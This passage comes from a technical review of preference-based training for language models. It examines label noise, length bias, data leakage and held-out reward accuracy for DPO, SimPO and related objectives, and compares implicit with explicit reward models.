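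The formula can be solved for the true accuracy given the observed one, but the answer depends heavily on $e$. An observed accuracy of 71% means a true accuracy of 76% if a tenth of the labels are wrong, and 92% if a quarter are. Agreement rates between annotators roughly indicate $e$. Two annotators who each err independently with probability $e$ agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, so the 72% agreement among the summarisation labellers corresponds to an error rate of about 17% for each of them.

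Some experiments deliberately add independent label flips. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for noisy preferences, swaps the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback training pairs with a fixed probability of up to 30%. Annotators' mistakes are less evenly spread. In the summarisation data, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

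If the hard pairs have more label errors, the formula gives the wrong total. In a test set that is half easy pairs, with 5% of labels wrong, and half hard pairs, with 35% wrong, the average error rate is still 20%. A reward that gets 95% of the easy pairs and 75% of the hard ones right has a true accuracy of 85%, as before, but its observed accuracy is 74%, not the 71% the formula gives. Label errors multiply the differences between rewards by 0.9 on the easy pairs and by 0.3 on the hard ones. The test is least able to separate rewards on the hard pairs, which may be where they differ most.

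A more serious problem arises when the reward makes the same mistakes as the annotators. With $a=0.85$ and $e=0.2$, the observed accuracy is 65% if the reward errs only on pairs with correct labels, but 95% if it errs only on pairs with wrong labels, so the 80% ceiling no longer holds. This may have happened in Bai and colleagues' 320 pairs, where their largest reward model matched the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. No reward could have done that if the researchers' judgements were correct and the crowdworkers' errors were random. Either the researchers also made many mistakes, or the model had learned preferences that the crowdworkers shared and the researchers did not.

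Some pairs may have no correct order. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,097 items in which the best response depends on the style the prompt requests. One item has several definitions of armed robbery. A terse, formal one is right for a reader who wants a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one is right for a workshop with teenagers. If the prompt had asked only what armed robbery is, two careful annotators could have picked different answers without either being wrong.

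### Recent audits

Estimates of the error rate in HH-RLHF vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five datasets, and it flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 6% of UltraFeedback. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) used a noise-resistant variant of DPO and estimates an error rate of about 25% for HH-RLHF.

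The 39% is almost certainly too high as a share of mislabelled pairs. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they appear to have judged each response on its own. A rejected response can be good and still be worse than the chosen one. If 39% of pairs had randomly flipped labels, no reward could score above 61% on average, and ordinary DPO training on this dataset easily exceeds that. The much lower figure for UltraFeedback doesn't show that GPT-4's labels are more correct, because a consistent bias would make wrong labels easy to predict, so they wouldn't look suspicious.

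Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for errors in the HH-RLHF test pairs. They measured how a language model's probability for the recorded label changed when the model first saw a similar labelled pair. They flagged the 450 most unusual pairs and had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each with the similar pair that contradicted it most. Gemini confirmed 191 errors. It also found fault with 18% of randomly selected test pairs, so the flagged pairs probably contain only a small share of the errors.

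These verdicts are uncertain too. When Song and colleagues repeated the check with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, any two of the three models agreed on 60% to 68% of the cases, and all three confirmed only 38 errors. No humans relabelled the pairs. Where the three judges disagreed with the original labels, the trained models in the study tended to match the judges, but this may partly reflect preferences that language models share.

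Correcting the confirmed errors in the test labels made little difference to reward accuracy. A DPO policy scored 68.5% on the original labels and 69.2% on the corrected ones. Song and colleagues also trained policies on three cleaned versions of the training data, and all four policies ranked in the same order on both sets of labels. This is mildly reassuring for comparisons between methods, although the corrections affected only about 2% of the test set.

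On the training pairs with confirmed label errors, the DPO reward agreed with the recorded label only 41% of the time, against 71% for clean pairs, even though the policy had trained on both. The policy had learned from the other pairs to rank many of the mislabelled pairs the opposite way. One-off errors like these mostly lower the measured accuracy of a good reward. The audit searched for labels that conflict with those of similar pairs, so it could easily have missed errors that annotators make consistently.

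*RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a version of UltraFeedback with new responses. The task is to classify a text by replying with only a number between 1 and 14. The chosen response begins with the correct number, 13, then continues with a long series of invented problems and solutions, many of them wrong. RE-PO's training method, which estimates how trustworthy each label is, gave this label a confidence of about 4%.

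### Length and style as shortcuts

A long, polished answer often looks better than a short one, and annotators pressed for time may judge by appearance. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how well a reward could do using length alone. They used three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of long answers to open-ended questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, in which a model wrote the better and worse responses under different instructions.

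| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Explicit reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Explicit reward model, length-balanced training data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

On each dataset, the length rule beats guessing by close to half as much as the reward model does. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues removed training pairs until longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points, though some of the drop may come from having less training data. They also found that when a reward model was confidently wrong about a training pair, it had usually scored the longer response higher.

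Length sometimes reflects real quality. A longer summary can cover more of the original post. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, people's preference for the trained model's summaries over the human-written ones fell by only about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Removing all length effects from a test set would also remove some real differences in quality.

Oprea and Bâra (2026, *Preference learning in shades of gray*) trained ten reward models on the text of HH-RLHF alone. None reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Adding four simple features (length, signs of a refusal, toxicity, and similarity between prompt and response) raised the best result to 0.84. Each feature had only a weak effect by itself, so the result shows that surface features together help to predict these labels, but it doesn't show that length accounts for most of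 the improvement.

This matters when comparing reward formulas, because they treat length differently. The summed log-likelihood is biased towards short responses. If it ranked by length alone, it would score 44% on WebGPT, 40% on Stack and 37% on RLCD. The log-ratio can favour either longer or shorter responses. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, regardless of content. A 200-token response then has a log-ratio of 4 and a 100-token response has 2, so the longer one ranks higher. If training lowers every token's log-probability by the same amount, the shorter one ranks higher. In both cases, the average log-likelihood changes equally for the two responses, so it still ranks them in the same order. One formula can therefore score higher than another on held-out pairs because its treatment of length happens to match the annotators' preferences.

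Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with a longer and a shorter chosen response would show how much the overall score depends on the mix of pairs in the test set. In an invented example, the chosen response is longer in 60% of test pairs. Reward A ranks 85% of those pairs correctly and 55% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 73%. Reward B gets 75% and 69%, for an overall accuracy of 72.6%. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, B would score higher than A, at 72% to 70%.

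Benchmarks can also control for style directly. Zhou and Li describe RM-Bench as a test of whether reward models are sensitive to subtle changes in content and resistant to style biases. A pair with a plain correct answer and an elaborately formatted wrong one can test this, because a reward that relies on formatting will score the wrong answer higher. An ordinary held-out split contains such pairs only by chance.

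### How training data leaks into the test

A held-out pair tests generalisation only if a policy can't rank it correctly by memorising the training data. Splitting a dataset by pair causes the most direct leak when several pairs share a prompt. Suppose UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores rank response A above B and B above C. If those two pairs are in the training set and A against C is in the test set, a policy that has memorised a high reward for A and a low one for C will rank the test pair correctly without having learned anything about quality. With six pairs per prompt and a random 5% of pairs held out, nearly every test pair would have other pairs from the same prompt in the training set.

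Splitting a conversation between training and test data can also leak labels. HH-RLHF conversations typically contain about four comparisons, and in the helpfulness data each conversation continues from the reply that the worker picked. The prompt of a later training pair can therefore contain the winning response from an earlier test pair. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course text, recommends splitting by prompt or conversation identifier, which prevents both kinds of leak.

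Removing exact duplicates is not enough to keep held-out data separate from training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of explicit reward models, discarded a pair only if its conversation, chosen response and rejected response all matched those of another pair. Pairs with the same prompt but different responses therefore remained. It also searched its data for word sequences that appear in RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, and used a language model to dismiss matches on common phrases. A paraphrased prompt could pass both this search and the duplicate check.

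Leaks between datasets are harder to notice, because public collections borrow from each other. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five open preference datasets and builds a new mixture from them, removing redundant and noisy samples. Lin and colleagues treat Nectar, another dataset with GPT-4 labels, as out-of-distribution for policies trained on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, but some of Nectar's prompts come from those two datasets. The responses differ, so the test still involves a shift, but a smaller one than it would with entirely new prompts. UltraFeedback also includes every prompt from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, which Lambert lists as a known case of contamination. Cui and colleagues checked for overlap with just three test sets and advised users to check their own test sets.

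Even when the test prompts are new, the training and test responses may come from the same models. A reward can then learn to recognise the stronger model's writing. Cui and colleagues tried to weaken this shortcut in UltraFeedback by including large and small models from the same family, so that similar styles would appear at different quality levels. The shortcut is much easier to learn in HH-Golden, one of the datasets used in *PLC-DPO*'s experiments, because HH-Golden replaces the preferred HH-RLHF responses with better ones generated later. Every chosen response therefore has a different origin from the rejected one, and a random split preserves that difference in the test set.

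The last kind of leak comes from the researchers' own choices. Lin and colleagues tuned learning rate, number of epochs and, for DPO, $\beta$ by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and they also report accuracy on such pairs as a result. For the larger Gemma model they list twelve DPO settings, with accuracies from 78.1% to 80.5%. Picking the best of several settings favours those that scored well by chance on that sample. If twelve settings were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard error of 0.9 points, the best score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The real bias is smaller when all the settings share the same test pairs, because their errors are then correlated. A third set of pairs, used for neither training nor tuning, would remove the bias.

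## Comparisons between objectives on a held-out split

In 2024, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's reward agreed with the labels on unseen UltraFeedback pairs more often than DPO's did, which they attributed to the design of their reward. The result could also come from a different loss, a wider hyperparameter search, or the way the test scores each policy. Later comparisons on held-out pairs differ on which objective does best.

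### The SimPO experiments

Meng and colleagues trained two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, in two setups each. In the base setup, they first taught the pretrained model to imitate conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and then ran preference optimisation on UltraFeedback pairs. In the instruct setup, they started from a released chat model and used pairs of that model's responses, labelled by PairRM.

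Training lasted one epoch for every objective, with a search over four learning rates. The searches over the other constants differed in size. DPO had three candidate values of $\beta$, which makes 12 combinations with the learning rates. SimPO had two values of $\beta$ and six of the target margin $\gamma$, which makes up to 48 combinations with the learning rates.

The main results are win rates. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answers to 805 questions with its own, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate of the nine objectives in all four setups, 3.6 to 4.8 points above the runner-up.

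The accuracy comparison covers only DPO and SimPO, each scored by its own reward formula. SimPO's accuracy was consistently higher. The paper shows the two accuracies in a chart but gives no percentages, so later work can cite only the direction of the result.

Meng and colleagues had a reason to expect a higher score from SimPO, because its reward rules out a mismatch they found in DPO. Almost half of the training pairs ranked correctly by DPO's reward had the opposite order by average log-likelihood. The mismatch is a good argument about generation, but it does not predict which reward will rank unseen pairs better. A log-ratio could rank 80% of new pairs correctly even if its underlying likelihoods ranked only 50% correctly.

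SimPO also needs no reference model, so training took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation.

### Removing one part of SimPO at a time

Meng and colleagues also trained SimPO without each of its two main components. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
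| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with $\gamma=0$ | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without length normalisation, SimPO's reward becomes the summed log-likelihood. The resulting policy wrote long, repetitive text and did worse than DPO in both setups. The sum tends to be lower for longer responses, so training has to raise the probabilities of long chosen responses a great deal to put them ahead. On training pairs where the chosen response was shorter, the policy still tended to give the rejected response the higher reward. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-likelihood was 0.82 for this policy, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

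Dropping the division by length is the closest the paper comes to changing only the reward formula, since the loss keeps its shape and neither version has a reference model. But it also changes the scale of the reward, so the test isn't quite clean. For two 200-token responses, a gap of 0.1 in average log-likelihood is a gap of 20 in the sum. With $\beta=2$, the reward margin goes from 0.2 to 40, and a target margin of 1.6 no longer has much effect. Some of the drop may therefore come from constants that don't suit the new scale. The paper gives no held-out accuracy for this variant.

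The target margin mattered much more in the base setup than in the instruct setup. Setting $\gamma$ to zero removed 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO in the base setup, but 1.2 of 5.3 points in the instruct setup, where the tuned $\gamma$ was only 0.3.

When Meng and colleagues then raised $\gamma$ step by step, held-out reward accuracy kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger values of $\gamma$ also spread out the reward margins and lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. Meng and colleagues warn that this can eventually make the model degenerate.

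The gradient of the loss may explain why accuracy rises. SimPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma-m)$, where $m$ is the current reward margin and $\gamma$ is the target margin. If the chosen response already leads by 2, the weight is 0.12 when $\gamma=0$ and 0.40 when $\gamma=1.6$. A larger target margin therefore gives more weight to pairs the policy already ranks correctly, and it moves the policy further from its starting point.

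Accuracy changed across these runs even though the reward formula stayed the same, so a difference in accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in reward design. The Mistral base policy used $\gamma=1.6$, the largest value in the search, while DPO's loss has no target margin. Part of SimPO's higher accuracy could therefore come from $\gamma$ rather than from averaging log-likelihoods. The accuracy comparison leaves out IPO, which would have been useful because it combines the log-ratio with a target for the gap.

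### Other explanations for the higher accuracy

Tuning is another possible explanation. SimPO's search was up to four times the size of DPO's, and DPO's may have missed the best settings. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried smaller values of $\beta$ for DPO and got the best win rates with 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral-7B. Both are below 0.01, the smallest value Meng and colleagues tried. The two training pipelines were similar but not identical, so this doesn't prove that the 2024 DPO policies were badly tuned, but it makes it quite likely that DPO could have done better.

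SimPO's score may also have started higher than DPO's. *ECHO* (2026), a paper on how preference optimisation can shrink a model's vocabulary, reports held-out accuracies on UltraFeedback of 60% and 61% for two pretrained Llama models and 62% for one with supervised fine-tuning. If the starting models in the SimPO experiments were similar, SimPO's reward began about ten points above chance. Some of that advantage could remain after training and be credited to SimPO.

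Finally, two objectives are too few to establish anything about a reward formula. ORPO and RRHF also compare average log-likelihoods, so they should benefit too if that formula generalises better. Both had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO in all four of Meng and colleagues' setups, though the extra likelihood term in their losses might explain this. Measuring held-out accuracy for these two would have taken little compute and tested the claim about reward design much more directly than comparing DPO with SimPO.

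### Scoring every policy with every formula

A better design would score each trained policy and the starting model with all three reward formulas. The table uses invented numbers to show what the results could look like.

| Policy | Log-ratio | Summed log-likelihood | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (all ties) | 44% | 58% |
| DPO | 70% | 49% | 61% |
| SimPO | 71% | 52% | 73% |

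When each policy is scored by its own formula, SimPO's held-out accuracy is 73% and DPO's is 70%. When both are scored by the log-ratio, SimPO leads by only 1 point, so training with SimPO raised the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one about as often as training with DPO did. The other 2 points come from scoring the SimPO policy by average log-likelihood instead of the log-ratio.

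There is another way to divide the difference. Going through the DPO row instead, changing the formula lowers the score by 9 points and changing the policy raises it by 12. The two calculations give different results because each policy does best on the formula it trained with, so the formula has no single effect. The results would be much easier to interpret if one policy led in every column. If the SimPO policy also beat the DPO policy by 3 points on the log-ratio, which is DPO's own measure, the scoring formula could not explain its lead.

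The table would separate the effect of scoring from that of training, but not the effects of the different parts of training. Separating those requires training new policies with the same loss, such as the Bradley-Terry loss, and varying only the formula inside it and whether there is a target margin. Three formulas, each with and without a margin, make six conditions. Each condition should get the same number of tuning runs, but not the same values of $\beta$, because the formulas have different scales. Running several seeds per condition would show how much of any gap is due to chance.

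Scoring existing policies takes less compute than training new ones. Hugging Face hosts Llama-3-8B-Instruct policies that Meng and colleagues trained with DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, R-DPO and SimPO. Scoring 2,000 held-out pairs with these six policies and their starting model would take 28,000 forward passes.

Nobody appears to have published the full design, only parts of it. Meng and colleagues scored a DPO policy by average log-likelihood, but on training pairs, and they did not report a SimPO policy's log-ratio. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) varied the formula inside a fixed training loss. Its objective raises the geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities and lowers that of the rejected response, with no constants to tune. Adding a reference model worsened most of the ten benchmark scores, as did removing length normalisation. With Llama-3-8B, the score on GSM8K,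 a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 51.0% to 45.2% with a reference model and to 44.3% without length normalisation. These results favour average log-likelihood as a training signal, but they are task scores, and a policy can improve at mathematics without improving at ranking held-out pairs.

### Held-out accuracy in later papers

Besides *ECHO*, two papers from 2026 report held-out accuracy for several objectives. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) covers DPO, SimPO, a normalised version of each (N-DPO and N-SimPO), and DPO combined with supervised fine-tuning. Its test pairs come from UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with a new method on Pythia-410m, a small language model.

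| Paper | Test pairs | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | UltraFeedback | SimPO above DPO (chart only) |
| Zhang and colleagues | UltraFeedback | DPO 52.4%, DDO-RM 56.0% |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF, HelpSteer2 | DPO 53–81%, SimPO 54–82%, N-DPO 55–94%, N-SimPO 56–82%, DPO with fine-tuning 32–66% |
| *ECHO* | UltraFeedback | Without preference training 60–62%, DPO 63%, SimPO 67–79% |

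*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* has the broadest comparison, with nine accuracies for each method. SimPO is ahead of DPO in four of the nine and behind in five. Seven of the gaps are smaller than 3 points, and in the other two DPO leads by more than 10. Changes within the DPO family made a larger difference. Normalising DPO's reward raised accuracy in seven cases, once from 55% to 82%, and combining DPO with supervised fine-tuning lowered it in eight. In three of those eight it fell below 50%, so the reward ranked most pairs opposite to their labels. If the fine-tuning term didn't change the reward formula, then a change in training alone moved accuracy by far more than the usual gap between DPO and SimPO.

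*ECHO* compares SimPO and DPO using an accuracy measure that puts DPO at a disadvantage. One SimPO run, with $\beta=2.0$ and $\gamma=1.6$ (the same values as the 2024 Mistral base policy), scored 67%, while a DPO run that updated all of the model's parameters scored 63%. Models without preference training score above 60% on this measure, so it must be based on likelihood, because their log-ratios would all be tied. The comparison therefore uses SimPO's kind of score for both policies. Accuracy itself also calls for caution, since two reward models gave the SimPO runs' responses lower scores than the untrained model's on most prompts.

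Zhang and colleagues' experiment has a similar bias towards the new method. DDO-RM takes the candidate responses to a prompt, two in this experiment, and turns their average log-likelihoods $s_i$ into probabilities. It then shifts these towards the responses that an explicit reward model scores highly:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp\big((s_i+\eta\,\tilde r_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((s_j+\eta\,\tilde r_j)/\tau\big)}$$

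Here $\tilde r_i$ is the reward model's score minus the average score under the current policy, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards $q$. Suppose the chosen response has an average log-likelihood of −1.2, the rejected one has −1.0, and the reward model scores the chosen one higher by 1. With $\eta=\tau=1$, the policy currently gives the chosen response a probability of 0.45, and its target probability under $q$ is 0.69.

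The test then ranks held-out pairs by the policy's average log-likelihood, which DDO-RM trains, whereas DPO trains the log-ratio. DDO-RM also learns from an explicit reward model, which DPO lacks. The paper gives no accuracy for the starting model, so readers cannot tell whether DPO's 52.4% is an improvement.

DDO-RM did better with all three random seeds, by 1.3, 4.3 and 5.4 points. A paired t-test on these three differences gives a p-value of about 0.10, so even which method is better is less certain than it looks from the averages. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a minimal sanity check and say that a fairer comparison would be with reinforcement learning using the same reward model.

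These papers do not support any general ordering of objectives by held-out accuracy. SimPO beats DPO in two of them, but the measure used in one of those favours SimPO. In the paper with the most comparisons, neither is reliably ahead. None of the papers in the table reports accuracies for IPO, KTO, CPO or ORPO.

### Comparisons under equal tuning

More of the evidence on tuning comes from win rates and task scores than from accuracy, and it shows how easily the ordering of objectives can change. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) trained DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback with the same fixed settings for three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They tested the policies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions. DPO scored higher on all three models, by 11.1% to 7.6%, 39.0% to 25.8% and 11.8% to 0.7%. On the last two, SimPO did worse than the model it started from. Its target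 margin was 0.2, below the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend, so the experiment is better evidence about untuned SimPO than about SimPO at its best.

Xiao and colleagues also found that SimPO's results depend heavily on $\gamma$ and that the best value varies between models. SimPO beats DPO in their table of win rates, but this should not count as a replication, because the AlpacaEval 2 figures for DPO, IPO, KTO, CPO, SLiC-HF and SimPO match those in the SimPO paper to the last decimal in all four setups.

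Tuning each objective separately does not always help the newer ones. *PORT* (2024), an earlier paper on mathematical reasoning, searched extensively for good settings for four objectives and still found DPO best on GSM8K. DPO scored 58.9%, compared with 56.4% for IPO, 55.4% for ORPO and 54.6% for KTO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most careful comparison. They put eight objectives through the same pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation, and tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each, usually with several learning rates. ORPO normally has no $\beta$ and includes its own fine-tuning term, so they added a $\beta$ and removed that term. They changed ASFT in the same way, and tuning its new $\beta$ raised its win rate on a summarisation task by 43 points, a difference rarely seen between published objectives.

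The next table shows their Arena-Hard win rates for Llama 3.1 8B beside Meng and colleagues' results for the base version of Llama-3-8B. Both groups fine-tuned their models on UltraChat and then trained them on UltraFeedback.

| Objective | Meng and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| IPO | 17.8% | 19.1% |
| ORPO | 10.8% | 20.9% |
| SimPO | 23.4% | 21.5% |

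The gap between best and worst shrinks from 12.6 points in the first column to 2.5 in the second, and ORPO rises from last place to second. The models and the versions of ORPO also differ, so tuning may not explain all of this. SimPO is still first, but the 95% intervals are about 2 points either way. With Mistral-7B, IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO the highest on Arena-Hard. On mathematics problems with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO and ORPO tied at 32.8%, and SimPO scored 31.5%. Using a reference model made no consistent difference.

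The distinction between pairwise and pointwise objectives held up better. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning their losses depend on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards. The other four, including ASFT, are pointwise, meaning they push the chosen response's reward up and the rejected one's down separately, whatever the gap. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, every pairwise objective beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard. If the labels were unrelated to performance, the four pairwise objectives would have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places. The pattern was weaker on a 3-billion-parameter model, and nearly all the objectives did equally well on summarisation.

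Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. If the chosen response to a prompt has a reward of 3 and the rejected one has a reward of 2, a pairwise logistic loss is already fairly low, at 0.31. A pointwise loss adds 2.13 for the rejected response alone, because its reward is well above zero. Training can reduce this term by lowering both rewards together, but this doesn't change which response ranks higher, so it cannot improve reward accuracy.

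They tested this idea on held-out pairs, but only in a toy problem. A very small neural network took one number for the prompt and one for the response and returned a score. When the data contained no differences between prompts, all the objectives reached the same test accuracy. When the researchers added a constant to both responses' values for half of the prompts, pairwise losses did better in networks with three hidden units, but not in networks with more than four. The result fits the explanation, but it cannot help to choose between reward formulas, because the network outputs its score directly instead of computing it from token probabilities, which makes DPO, SimPO and ORPO the same objective.

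## Controlled experiments on implicit and explicit rewards

The network in that toy problem works like a very small explicit reward model. Researchers can test what changes when the reward comes from token probabilities instead by training a full-size explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs, starting from the same language model. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found the two about equally accurate on unseen pairs from the training dataset, while the explicit model did better on other datasets. In 2025, Razin and colleagues found the explicit model much more accurate on unseen pairs from the chat dataset they trained on, but the implicit rewards of their chat-trained policies did better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues used far smaller training sets, which may explain much of the disagreement.

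### Three starting models and six datasets

Lin and colleagues started from instruction-following versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each on Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, then tested it on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets: the two training sets not used in that run, plus Nectar, WebGPT and the summarisation data. The explicit models trained for one epoch. The DPO policies trained for two, with a fifth of the explicit models' learning rate and $\beta=0.03$. Lin and colleagues had tuned these settings on UltraFeedback with the Gemma models and reused them for every run. The table shows averages over three seeds.

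| Starting model | Training set | In-distribution, implicit | In-distribution, explicit | Out-of-distribution, implicit | Out-of-distribution, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
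| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

In-distribution, the explicit model leads in four rows, trails in four and ties in one, with an average difference of less than 0.1 points. Out-of-distribution, it leads in all nine rows, by an average of 2.8 points, which Lin and colleagues round to 3. They also report a maximum gap of 7 points, but no row in the table has a gap above 4.9, so the 7 presumably comes from a single test set.

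Lin and colleagues also report that the explicit model won 52.4% of the time in-distribution and 95.2% out-of-distribution. These percentages fit 11 and 20 wins out of 21, but nine combinations with three seeds each would make 27 runs, so the count may omit some runs.

The accuracy ranking of the implicit and explicit rewards reversed most clearly for Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF. Its implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit model on unseen HH-RLHF pairs (75.3% to 71.7%) but 2 points less accurate on the other datasets (66.3% to 68.3%). A researcher who chose between them using an ordinary held-out split would have picked the one that was worse on the other datasets. The DPO policy may have learned habits of the HH-RLHF crowdworkers that other annotators did not share, but Lin and colleagues did not test this. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B show the same reversal after training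 on Arena, although Gemma-7B's accuracy there varied by more than 3 points between seeds, so neither of its differences is strong evidence.

Lin and colleagues break down the results by test set only for Gemma-2B, where the picture is more mixed. The explicit model leads in 11 of 15 out-of-distribution tests, with its largest lead, 5.0 points, on Nectar after training on HH-RLHF. The implicit reward leads by about 1 point on UltraFeedback and Nectar after training on Arena, and on summarisation after training on HH-RLHF. The remaining test is nearly a tie.

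Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward generalises worst when both prompts and responses change a lot, and generalises well between similar datasets such as Arena and Nectar, which both contain chat. But when the models were trained on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, which share some prompts with Nectar, the explicit model scored more than 4 points higher than the implicit one on Nectar, so shared prompts evidently did not keep the implicit reward from falling behind.

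The breakdown also gives smaller gaps than the main table. For Gemma-2B, the explicit reward's average lead over the five test sets is 0.8, 2.4 and 3.1 points for the three training sets, compared with 3.0, 4.4 and 3.6 in the main table. The breakdown probably uses fewer seeds or different runs. The explicit reward leads on average in both, but the size of its lead looks less certain.

### New prompts, new responses and RewardBench

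Switching datasets changes prompts, responses and annotators at once, so Lin and colleagues also ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, labelled by the same people. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and generated new answers with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one of which had been trained with iterative DPO. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs using UltraFeedback's original procedure.

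The explicit model did better in both tests, though the paper shows the results only in charts. The shift doesn't explain all of its lead on the new responses, because Gemma-2B's explicit model was already 2.7 points ahead on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs.

Lin and colleagues also scored the Gemma-2B rewards on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training set | Reward | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
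|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Implicit | 95.8% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 73.6% | 60.1% |
| Arena | Explicit | 89.6% | 35.9% | 37.7% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Implicit | 65.6% | 47.7% | 68.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Explicit | 89.3% | 40.4% | 74.1% | 70.3% | 68.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Implicit | 93.8% | 39.1% | 50.5% | 71.7% | 63.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Explicit | 95.8% | 46.6% | 52.4% | 83.0% | 69.4% |

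The explicit model has the higher average after training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, but not on Arena. Lin and colleagues suspect that the Arena result reflects the two chat categories in RewardBench. That can't be the main reason, since the implicit reward's biggest lead after Arena training is in reasoning, at 11.6 points. In hard chat, all six rewards rank most pairs in the wrong order, so a lead in that category only means getting fewer pairs wrong.

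### Using each reward to label new pairs

To test whether the difference affects the final model, Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO with each reward as the labeller. They first trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with DPO. They then followed much the same cycle as Chen, Liu and colleagues' bootstrapping method, with new prompts and eight responses to each, but kept the labelling reward fixed instead of letting it change with the policy.

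| Labeller | Starting model | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Over two rounds, labels from the explicit model raised the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval by 3.8 points, and labels from the implicit reward raised it by 1.0. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. With 805 questions, a win rate near 12% has a standard error of about 1 point, and the paper reports a single result for each labeller, so the final gap of 2.7 points is suggestive at best. The direction of the gap agrees with the accuracy results, and here both the prompts and the responses are new to the reward.

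### Razin and colleagues' chat and mathematics experiments

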